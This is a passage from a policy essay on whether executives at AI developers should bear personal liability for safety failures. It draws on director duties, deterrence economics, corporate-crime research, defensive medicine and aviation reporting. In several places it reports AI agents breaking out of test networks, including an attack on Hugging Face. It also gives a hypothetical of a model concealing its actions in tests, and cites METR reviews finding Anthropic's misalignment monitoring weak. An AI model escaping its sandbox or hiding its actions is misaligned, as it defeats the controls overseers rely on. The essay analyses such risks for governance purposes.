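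The Responsible Scaling Officer is a less obvious choice. Anthropic's policy concentrates on catastrophic risks, and its risk reports cover models the company has already deployed publicly or, in some cases, internally. A wrong network setting can easily go unnoticed under such a system. The officer would bear more responsibility if someone had warned them that the tests were unsafe.

The chief executive could have known that AI agents sometimes escape, but probably not that this environment was open. Once the first incident came to light, the chief executive had a clear reason to order a check of every test network. The disclosure dates do not show whether Anthropic acted quickly enough, because a company may find and disclose an older incident after a newer one.

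Anthropic's directors owe only Delaware's undemanding duty of oversight. If they owed the due diligence duty in Australian and New Zealand law, its six steps would require roughly the following:

1. Keep their knowledge up to date. Directors learn how models have escaped from tests, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.
2. Understand the business and its hazards. They find out where the company tests hacking skills, who runs the tests and what a model could reach if it got out.
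3. Provide resources and processes. They approve money for isolated networks and make sure that launch dates leave time to check them.
4. Get information and respond to it. They ask to hear about escapes and near misses within days. Anthropic's policy gives the board quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy, and prompt notice of confirmed ones that involve a material safety risk. But a misconfigured network might not breach the policy at all.
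5. Meet legal duties. They check that managers know which incidents they must report to California under SB 53.
6. Verify. They have outsiders try to reach the internet from inside a test network. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its main procedures and not how well they worked.

None of these steps requires a director to read a configuration file. A board that took all six would have met its duty even if it missed the fault.

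### When the safety chief is overruled

If the head of safety advises against a release and the chief executive goes ahead, the chief executive should answer for the decision. Punishing the head of safety would be unfair, because they lacked the power to stop the release. It would also give the chief executive someone to blame. The head of safety should still answer for the accuracy of the advice, and should tell the board if the release seems to break the company's own rules.

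A legislator could strengthen this arrangement by requiring a chief executive who rejects the advice to send the board both the advice and written reasons for rejecting it. The directors could then reverse the decision, as OpenAI's board can, and could not later claim that they hadn't been told about the advice.

A safety chief with a veto shares responsibility for a release if they believe it is unsafe but approve it because colleagues are impatient. Some capable people may refuse the job on those terms. But the alternative is a safety chief whom the chief executive can ignore, which is worse when the risk is catastrophic.

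Committees create a similar difficulty, since every member can blame the majority. OpenAI's advisory group partly avoids this by giving its chair the final say on the group's recommendations. If a committee approves releases, a member who argued against a release for good reasons and was outvoted would probably have taken reasonable steps, while a member who stayed silent would have a weaker defence.

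### Founders, parent companies and executives abroad

A board's power to stop a release may be weaker than it looks if a founder controls the votes that elect the directors. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, but he is also its chief executive, so he would be responsible in any case. It is less clear whether Larry Page and Sergey Brin would be, because they control a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and sit on its board, but neither is its chief executive.

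Owning voting shares should not be enough for personal liability, because a shareholder may have nothing to do with a particular model. But a founder who tells managers to release the model has made that decision, whatever title the founder holds. South Korea's Supreme Court took this approach in the Aricell case, although the acquittal of the Sampyo group's chairman shows how hard it can be to prove that someone held such power.

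The same question about power arises when an AI developer has a parent company. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and xAI is part of SpaceX. If the parent decides how many safety engineers the developer can hire, the developer's head fails the third test, and an executive at the parent should share responsibility.

OpenAI's European arrangements show that legal duties can be divided differently from power. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework makes an American company responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They may be able to keep a model off the European market, but the final decision under the Preparedness Framework belongs to the chief executive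 in California or a person he designates. It would be fair to hold the Irish directors responsible for European releases, but not for a training run they could not stop.

A regulator may struggle to punish an executive who lives abroad. If it required a local representative, the company could appoint someone without power to take the blame. The regulator could instead allow the company to sell its most capable models only if the decision-maker at its parent company accepts the responsible role in writing. If that person refused to cooperate, the regulator could restrict the company's sales even if it could not bring the person to court. British financial regulators similarly require approval for a parent company's manager who has significant influence over a British firm.

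### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. Nobody can then shut down every copy. xAI, for example, could switch off a dangerous system that it runs itself, but not a copy on a stranger's computer.

The authority to stop the activity ends at publication, so responsibility should fall mainly on whoever approves publication. That person should expect users to remove the safeguards, but should not have to answer for every later modification, especially one that adds an ability nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

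Meta's framework partly accounts for this difference. The company usually tests a model before adding safeguards, and it updates its risk report if a model moves from a closed to an open release. Google can accept the security risk of publishing a model's weights if it judges the benefits to be greater. That judgment may be reasonable, but publication can't be undone, so the public should know who made the decision.

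### Do specialists take the blame?

Two American cases have made security chiefs worry that they will take the blame for failures their chief executives were also responsible for. In November 2016, hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had stolen the company's data, which included records of about 57 million users and drivers. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified to the FTC, which was investigating a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

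In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025). Sullivan had told Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, about the breach and the plan to handle it as a reward payment. The judge thought Kalanick was just as culpable, but prosecutors never charged him.

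Sullivan was convicted for the cover-up, not for failing to prevent the theft. He met most of the four tests, because he ran the response, knew the facts and could arrange the payment. It was therefore fair to hold him responsible, but it is much harder to justify excusing a chief executive who also knew and had more power to stop the cover-up.

Timothy Brown's case better supports the specialists' complaint. He led security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers used to reach its customers in an attack discovered in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, sued the company and Brown, but not the chief executive, for misleading investors. It alleged that a statement on the company's website exaggerated its security while Brown was discussing serious weaknesses internally.

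In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims in *SEC v. SolarWinds*, but let the fraud claim about the website statement continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. He still spent two years as a defendant. Brown knew about the weaknesses and could have corrected the statement, but the company's leaders controlled most of the money needed to fix its security.

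Specialists are easier to pursue because they write the technical statements and receive the warnings, while a chief executive may have seen only a summary. But two well-known cases, Sullivan's and Brown's, do not establish that specialists usually take the blame. The FTC's order against Drizly named its chief executive, and Florida is suing Sam Altman but not OpenAI's safety staff. The Sullivan and Brown cases also concerned what people told, or failed to tell, regulators and investors, not the decision to run a dangerous system.

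At an AI developer, the head of security should answer for a false report about whether a test network was isolated. If the report is accurate and the chief executive refuses to pay for repairs, the chief executive should answer for the consequences.

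## Does personal exposure lead executives to safer decisions?

Personal exposure can make executives more cautious, but the best evidence comes from nineteenth-century bankers who could lose their own property. In research on modern corporate crime, punishing people or companies has mostly weak and inconsistent effects, and little of that research concerns safety. No studies of AI executives appear to exist, so the debate about them relies on economic theory, personal experience and analogy.

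### Why a fine on the company may fail

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent that harm. That reason weakens if the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model that causes $500 billion of damage. The shareholders can lose only their $50 billion, so the other 90% of the damage costs them nothing. A larger fine would not change that.

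Even when a company can pay for the harm it causes, its managers may gain from a risk that hurts the company. An executive who earns a bonus for launching a product this year may work elsewhere by the time the product injures someone.

Some executives also treat penalties as a cost of doing business, as Don Blankenship did at Massey Energy. This is a weaker reason to pursue individuals, because legislators could often solve the problem by raising fines.

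### Can a company discipline its own staff?

A company that has to pay for accidents can discourage carelessness by dismissing careless staff or withholding their pay. The state would only need to punish the company if this always worked, but Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, showed why it often doesn't.

In their example, an employee's carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1% to 4%. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. An extra 3% chance of losing that sum costs the employee only about $970 on average, so the employee does better by being careless.

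If the state can take another $100,000 from the employee after an accident, the extra 3% risk costs the employee about $4,000, twice the cost of taking care. The company has to raise wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but it has fewer accidents to pay for. Its cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000, so it should welcome the fine. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the employee's fine from what the company owes, because otherwise the company would pay for part of the harm twice, once directly and once through wages.

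They assume the state can collect more than an employer because it can jail people who don't pay. If that is not enough, the state can use prison as the penalty itself. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise treat prison as a second-best option when a person has too little money for a fine to work.

Prison burdens society as well as the prisoner. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend punishing employees only if they fall below a set standard of care, while making the company pay whether or not anyone was careless. Employees have a strong reason to meet the standard because doing so spares them any penalty, and the state rarely has to punish anyone.

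This reasoning fits an engineer better than a chief executive. It assumes the company wants its staff to be careful, but the chief executive largely decides what the company wants. The board is supposed to discipline the chief executive, but it may be unable to if he or she controls the votes that elect the directors.

The example also assumes that the company can pay for all the harm. When it can't, it has less reason to discipline anyone. Fining an executive would hardly help, since few executives have more money than the companies they run. Prison and disqualification could still deter executives, because these penalties can be imposed even if the company is bankrupt.

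The wealth of AI executives weakens the case for personal liability for smaller accidents. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, where an accident would cost $1 million, the company can persuade an employee to take enough care only if it can take at least $939,000 from them. Few employees have that much, but an AI developer's executives may hold shares worth far more. A board could make them forfeit those shares after a safety failure without a prosecutor's help.

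### A worked example: releasing a model early

Suppose an executive can release a model a month early by skipping the last safety tests. The early release would add $1 billion to the company's value. The executive owns 0.01% of the company and would gain $100,000.

Skipping the tests raises the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points. If one happens, a court has a 20% chance of convicting the executive. A conviction would cost the executive the equivalent of $20 million: a $12 million fine, plus the $8 million the executive would pay to avoid prison and a ruined career. The expected penalty for skipping the tests is 0.05 × 0.20 × $20 million, or $200,000, so a purely selfish executive would run them.

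The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Executive's gain | Expected penalty | Release early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| The chance of conviction after an accident falls to 5% | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The company or an insurer pays the fine | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| The executive owns 1% of the company | $10 million | $200,000 | Yes |
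| Skipping the tests is itself an offence, with a 20% chance of conviction and a $2 million penalty | $100,000 | $400,000 | No |

The size of the executive's stake makes the biggest difference. With a 1% stake, the expected penalty would be only $1 million even if every accident led to a conviction, against a gain of $10 million. If the chance of conviction stayed at 20%, the penalty would have to feel as bad as losing $1 billion to offset that gain.

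However, an executive with a large stake also loses more when the company does. If the accident cost the company $40 billion, a 1% owner would lose $400 million. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $20 million, twice the gain from releasing early. Making the company pay may therefore influence a rich founder more than a personal fine would, provided the company can pay and the founder has not sold the shares.

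The last row of the table suggests another way to strengthen the threat. A penalty that applies only after an accident loses most of its deterrent effect when accidents are rare. If prosecutors can act as soon as someone skips a test, as they could under a due diligence duty, a penalty one-tenth the size deters twice as much.

Real executives don't decide this way. Some would never risk other people's lives for a bonus, and some would fear even a tiny chance of prison. Others may ignore a 1% risk, especially if nobody they know has gone to prison for such a decision.

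### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Researchers can rarely compare managers who do the same job but have different amounts to lose. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, found such a case in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws there protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, which limited the liability of bankers who married after a law took effect but not of those who had married earlier.

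Banks whose managers had married after the law changed borrowed more heavily relative to their capital. They made more risky and fraudulent loans and took longer to admit losses. When a depression came in 1873, they lost more of their capital and their depositors' money. The effects were strongest where the law had reduced a banker's liability the most.

This is better evidence than a survey, because it covers both the risks the bankers took and the losses that followed. The bankers who married later were probably younger, and young bankers may take more risks regardless of their liability. But age alone would not obviously explain why the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen most.

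The study is weaker evidence for threatening executives with prison than for making them bear part of a loss. The bankers risked losing family property to creditors, whereas an AI executive might face a small chance of prosecution for an accident that may never happen.

Liability may also change who is willing to take part in a business. Under a rule called double liability, shareholders of a failed bank could lose their investment and have to pay in as much again. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* found that banks under this rule had fewer shareholders, with larger stakes. Personal liability at AI companies could similarly change who agrees to run them, as well as how those people behave once in charge.

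### What research on corporate crime found

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 studies that met the criteria for their Campbell Collaboration review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. The studies examined whether laws, punishments and regulation reduced offending by companies and the people who work for them. Some measured actual offences, while others asked people what they would do in imagined situations.

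The table gives some of the average correlations across studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time. Zero means no relationship, and a positive number means that a higher level of the measure went with less offending.

| Measure | Whose offending? | Number of estimates | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
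| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in offending, and the correlations for combined measures account for about 1%. The results for regulatory policy depend on the type of study. Eight estimates that compared groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect. Of the 25 averages in the whole review, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

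Even the small effects may be overestimates. Studies of punishment found more deterrence when they were not experiments or did not control for other possible causes. Studies based on self-reports also usually found more deterrence than those based on official records, although official records miss undetected offences.

For financial crime, heavier punishment of individuals was associated with more offending. Simpson and colleagues thought this might indicate that punishing companies works better in such cases. But it could also mean that regulators punish more people where there is more crime. A study that measures punishment and offending at the same time cannot easily separate the two explanations.

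The review contains little evidence on safety. Breaches of American workplace safety law accounted for 6.9% of its estimates, compared with 47.8% for environmental offences and 30.2% for financial ones. Most of the research also measured offending rather than injuries, which is a limitation because a company can break a reporting rule without hurting anyone or have a disaster while obeying every rule.

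*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by the same group, used 80 estimates from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone, and it did so only in some types of study.

These results seriously undermine the claim that punishing executives is known to work, but they are much weaker evidence that it could never work. Simpson and colleagues noted that companies and their staff usually face a low chance of detection and a mild penalty, so most of the research could test only weak enforcement. Neither the Korean death figures nor the PRA's survey of British finance settles whether punishing executives works.

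### What British directors thought

The British government has twice considered whether directors needed stronger safety duties. In June 2004, a minister told MPs that research had found the voluntary approach was working and that no more legislation was needed, according to UK Parliament. The following year, the government asked for another evaluation of the measures on directors' responsibility, according to HSE.

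In an HSE-funded survey, only a minority of directors and managers mentioned legal duties when asked what would be effective, but most agreed that defining directors' duties in law would be useful. Few volunteered that such duties would deter people from becoming directors or turn safety into liability management.

Directors who don't mention the law unprompted may have other reasons to care about safety, or they may seldom think about prosecution because it is so rare. It is also easy to agree that a duty would be useful when someone suggests it. The survey recorded what directors believed would affect them, and people often misjudge their own motives.

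In October 2007, HSE and the Institute of Directors published guidance that encouraged directors to lead on safety, but Britain did not create a due diligence duty like Australia's. HSE's *Director leadership behaviour research* later examined what directors meant when they claimed to have acted on the guidance. A director who says that safety is on the agenda may have approved a new machine guard or merely listened to a report.

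### The case for personal liability at AI companies

Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI, argues from experience that personal exposure makes executives more careful. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and says his legal responsibility for its products kept him awake at night. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) writes that a checklist sets out what a company should test, but "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list". He says this exposure also leads executives to make sure they hear about problems early and to delay a product even when that costs money.

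Tsetis's support for new liability for AI developers' leaders is more notable because he invests in these companies and might be expected to oppose it. But he also argues that liability would help AI companies by earning customers' trust, so he may not be arguing against his own interests. His account is also limited evidence because it is one founder's memory of his own behaviour, and he cannot know how he would have run the company without the threat.

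Tsetis's proposed rule would mainly punish AI leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, ignore warnings or hide problems. A further problem is that, like other rules that depend on knowledge, it would give executives less reason to look for unlisted risks. He partly avoids this by also wanting consequences for leaders who underfund their safety teams.

The economist Dean Baker goes further in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026) and wants AI executives to face criminal liability. He does not trust the present American government to regulate AI well, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. He imagines one AI system hacking a city's traffic lights, another falsifying the results of a drug trial and a third destroying a bank's records. Each is very unlikely, he argues, but so many such disasters are possible that one will probably happen.

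Baker compares releasing or testing AI without proper safeguards to driving drunk. The comparison is useful because the law punishes drunk drivers before they hit anyone. Police can measure a driver's blood alcohol and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no equivalent measurement for whether a new model is safe enough to release. The comparison therefore supports a narrow offence, such as testing a model's hacking skills on an open network, better than the broad liability Baker wants.

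### The case for making only the company liable

Some supporters of tougher AI laws would put pressure on companies rather than executives. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes company liability as possibly one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm, because it gives developers a financial reason to find and test for risks before release. Developers take this liability seriously, and *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two companies backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes.

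In Tech Policy Press, the lawyer and researcher Darryl Slabe proposes a criminal offence for companies whose AI systems cause serious harm. A company that developed the system and used or released it would be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not have to find a guilty employee. Slabe models this on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, and accepts that such offences rarely lead to convictions. He hopes the threat would change how developers work.

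Slabe would keep the defence of reasonable precautions because convicting careful companies would discourage valuable work. He argues that society loses little if a strict rule deters some companies from transporting nuclear waste, but could lose a great deal if one discouraged useful AI. The same argument applies with more force to individuals. A cautious executive who fears prison for an honest mistake may turn down the job, and it may go to someone who worries less.

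Company liability is also easier to apply than personal liability, because a court doesn't have to decide which executive was at fault. Executives with large shareholdings still lose money when their company pays damages. These advantages, and the weak evidence that punishing individuals reduces corporate crime, make a good case for starting with company liability.

But that case depends on the company being able to pay, so it is much less convincing for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. It is also weak when an executive owns few shares or plans to leave soon.

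### What is different about AI companies?

Competition can weaken the effect of personal liability on executives' decisions. An executive who delays a model may lose customers to a rival and lose their job as a result, while the legal risk of releasing it remains distant. If the same law applied to every competitor, each executive would have less reason to fear that the others would rush ahead. A law that covers only one country would reduce that fear only partly.

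A disaster could destroy the value of AI leaders' shares, so Tsetis exaggerates in complaining that they stand to make billions from their decisions while "risking nothing personally". But if an executive believes that the first company to build a very powerful model will take most of the market, waiting may seem almost as bad as an accident. A personal fine would do little to change that calculation, but the prospect of prison might change it.

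Because disasters are rare, executives find it harder to learn from other people's punishment. A depression exposed the New England bankers' bad loans within a few years, but an AI executive could take a serious risk many times without any visible harm. Even smaller failures can go undetected. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic found the first three of its models' break-ins only by reviewing its tests after the Hugging Face attack. Prosecutors are unlikely to detect such failures unless companies have to look for and report them.

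Personal liability can also make executives too cautious when the science is uncertain. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if courts sometimes punish people who took enough care, employees may take excessive precautions or avoid worthwhile activities. Courts are more likely to make this mistake when experts disagree about which tests an AI model needs. An executive might then cancel a useful medical model because nobody can say how much testing would satisfy a jury.

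## Does personal liability produce defensive paperwork and silence?

Fear of punishment can lead people to keep needless records and hide mistakes, but nobody appears to have measured how often this happens among executives who are personally liable for safety. The best evidence concerns doctors and air traffic controllers, whose work is quite different from running a company.

Critics of personal liability often treat four effects as one, though they have different causes and remedies. Suppose a new law makes the chief executive of an AI developer liable for releasing a dangerous model. She could protect herself in any of four ways.

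| Effect | What she might do | How it protects her | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra records | Have six managers sign a form before each release | The signatures suggest that she took care | Often none |
| Avoiding useful but risky work | Cancel a model that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases | A model that nobody uses cannot hurt anyone | Removes the risk, but patients lose the benefit |
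| Not looking | Drop a test of the model's hacking ability | She cannot know of a danger that nobody has found | The danger remains |
| Not reporting | Tell staff to phone her, and not to write, when a test fails | No document proves that she knew | People who could fix the problem may never hear of it |

Whether personal liability produces paperwork or silence depends largely on how the law defines the offence. If a chief executive is guilty only when she knew of the danger, she benefits from not looking for it. If the law requires her to check, she risks liability by not looking, but she has more reason to keep records of her checks.

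### Extra records

A form takes little effort to fill in, and it can protect the person who signs it even if it does nothing about the hazard. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish the activities companies carry out to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are mainly a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of their purpose.

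*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety staff concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and affirming that the company valued it. The staff found it harder to get physical changes made. Many could not say what a particular task was meant to achieve, and line managers put their own objectives ahead of the safety staff's advice.

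Rae, Provan and other colleagues described the build-up of useless procedures and documents as "safety clutter". It grows when two departments ask for the same information, when a company applies a rule for one dangerous job to every job, or when a procedure goes into more detail than the work needs. The safety software company myosh quotes a researcher who said that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that, after a serious accident, construction companies often imposed broad requirements on work that did not involve the danger, and later found them hard to remove.

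This research is good evidence that clutter exists but weak evidence that personal liability causes it. Accidents and outside pressure also produce clutter, and New Zealand's government blamed over-compliance on companies' duties, not officers' duties. The chains of signatures that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are a closer parallel, because that law required named officers to certify financial reports.

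The Australian lawyer Greg Smith argues in *Paper Safe* (2018) that such documents are often a poor legal defence. A prosecutor can compare a written procedure with what workers did and use any gap as evidence against the company. This happened at Ports of Auckland, where workers cut corners on safety rules, and at Aricell, whose risk-assessment plan did not address lithium fires. But careful records helped to acquit Mitchell Doble, the director of Miller Logistics. Executives therefore have good reason to keep records and some reason to make sure they are accurate.

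### Defensive medicine

Doctors who fear lawsuits can order tests their patients don't need, or turn away patients whose treatment might go wrong. In a study published in 2005, Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors about this. The doctors worked in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, at a time when malpractice insurance was expensive and hard to find. Of those surveyed, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 42% said they had restricted their work in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

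Testing what doctors do is harder because few places let some patients sue but not other, similar patients, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* explains. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied one such place, the American military's health system. Soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their families could, and everyone could sue a civilian hospital. When military hospitals closed, some soldiers had to switch to civilian hospitals, which they could sue. Frakes and Gruber used these differences to estimate that immunity from lawsuits cut inpatient spending by 5% with no measurable harm to patients, though they called the evidence suggestive.

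These results are compatible because 93% is a share of doctors and 5% is a share of spending. A surgeon who orders one needless scan a month can truthfully report practising defensive medicine while adding little to spending. If 93 out of 100 doctors each spent 5% more than necessary and the other seven spent nothing extra, total spending would rise by about 4.7%.

The survey may also exaggerate the effect. It covered the specialists with the most to fear from lawsuits, and doctors who wanted limits on lawsuits had a reason to blame lawsuits for tests they might have ordered anyway. The military study, however, may understate the effect of personal liability. Families treated at military hospitals had to sue the government rather than the doctor, so part of the comparison involved no personal claims.

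Liability does not always lead doctors to do more. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, the same two economists found that immunity increased caesareans and the intensity of treatment during childbirth. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have made doctors more restrained in childbirth cases, while increasing inpatient spending overall. It's therefore hard to predict how executives would react just from knowing that they fear punishment. An executive might order more tests of a medical AI model or cancel it. The patients whom the cancelled model would have helped could hardly sue, so the law would give her little reason to consider them.

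### Not looking for problems

A test can reveal a danger that an executive then has to deal with. She may have to delay a release, and if she doesn't, prosecutors may use the result as evidence against her. There is little direct evidence that people avoid testing for this reason, partly because a researcher would have to count tests that people decided not to run.

Doctors in Pennsylvania reported doing the opposite, ordering more tests because they feared lawsuits. The likely reason is that a patient can sue a doctor for missing a tumour. Doctors can be liable for negligence if they fail to look, so ignorance protects them much less than it protects a director charged with an offence that requires knowledge.

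### Prosecution and incident reports in aviation

In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam aborted its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. Sidney Dekker, who also worked on the study of safety staff, writes in *Just Culture* that controllers' incident reports fell by half in the following year.

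In 2001 Denmark changed its law to give aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. Reports to Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

Both changes were large, but the evidence for each is a before-and-after comparison in one small country. Denmark also made reporting compulsory and introduced a penalty for failing to report, so protection may not explain the whole change there. More reports are useful only if someone acts on them, and the Danish figures don't show how many accidents the additional reports prevented. Still, the results fit the explanation that people are less willing to write down a mistake if the authorities may prosecute them for it.

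Aviation regulators have set sensible limits on this protection. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation there within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. European Union rules adopted in 2014 bar states from bringing proceedings over unintentional breaches they learn of only through a report. The rules leave national criminal law in place and do not protect anyone who commits wilful misconduct or seriously disregards an obvious risk.

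These protections mainly help people who report their own mistakes, but the report an executive fears usually comes from someone else.

### Written warnings at AI companies

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model concealed its actions in three of 40 tests. She would normally email the results to the head of safety and perhaps the chief executive. That email would be valuable to a prosecutor, as a reply to the monthly safety report was in the example of the broken machine guard. An executive worried about liability might ask staff to phone instead, have them send findings to a lawyer first, or approve fewer tests.

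Involving lawyers may keep less secret than an executive expects. American law generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an email does not make a test log privileged. Sending findings through lawyers can still delay a warning or keep it from the engineers who need it. Reporting findings by phone causes a similar problem, because an engineer who joins the project six months later has no record of the call to read.

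There appears to be no public evidence that personal liability has led AI companies to produce defensive paperwork or keep silent about safety problems. The argument that it would rests on incentives and on a comparison with aviation, where the people who stopped reporting faced prosecution themselves.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how much outsiders can learn from candid internal documents. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. It gave METR a fuller private version.

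Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer never intended. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this October review but did neither.

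In November Anthropic withheld much more. METR had spent over eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also let METR say that there were redactions and list in general terms what they covered, so readers at least knew they could not check the conclusions themselves.

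Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report said about how much AI had sped up the company's research. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

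None of this is evidence that personal liability had an effect. Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers, and nothing METR published suggests that an executive feared prosecution.

Anthropic also made some damaging admissions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous uses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses another disclosure, about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A prosecutor could use statements like these against whoever was responsible for the safeguards. The public would lose such disclosures if a new law made Anthropic's executives more guarded, but the disclosures don't show whether a law would have that effect.

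### Protecting honest reports

Protection for people who report problems has the best evidence behind it, mostly from aviation. An AI law could use the same approach, so that if an engineer reports within ten days that she left a test network open to the internet, prosecutors could not use her report against her. The protection should not extend to an executive who reads the report and leaves the network open. Otherwise executives could escape liability by having every problem sent to them in a protected report.

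Whistleblower rights help when a manager ignores or buries a report. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Most of the evidence that such rights work comes from fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in American healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in healthcare can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, so the difference may be due more to such rewards, which SB 53 does not offer, than to protection from dismissal.

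### Duties to look and to verify

When officers have a duty to verify, a signature alone gives them less protection, as Tony Gibson found at Ports of Auckland, although his conviction doesn't show that such duties prevent injuries. It also matters what they verify, because an executive who checks only that a testing policy exists learns very little about the AI model. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, presented at a forum for Australian inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) asked what evidence inspectors rely on when they try to influence frontline work by regulating management systems.

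Legislators can also punish executives for failing to check for risks. The due diligence duty does this, as does California's perjury rule for people who swear to things they know they have not checked. The doctors' behaviour suggests that such a threat can produce more testing, although some of it may be wasted. But an executive can order easy tests, or hide the result of a hard one. A law that punishes her for not testing also needs a penalty for concealment that outweighs what she would gain by going ahead with the release.

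### Outside evaluators

Preparing records for an outside evaluator can lead a company to problems it had missed. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models covered about 141,000 test records but missed some tests in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the missed tests in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in among them. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

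Evaluators can also catch mistakes in a company's reasoning. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report did not show this.

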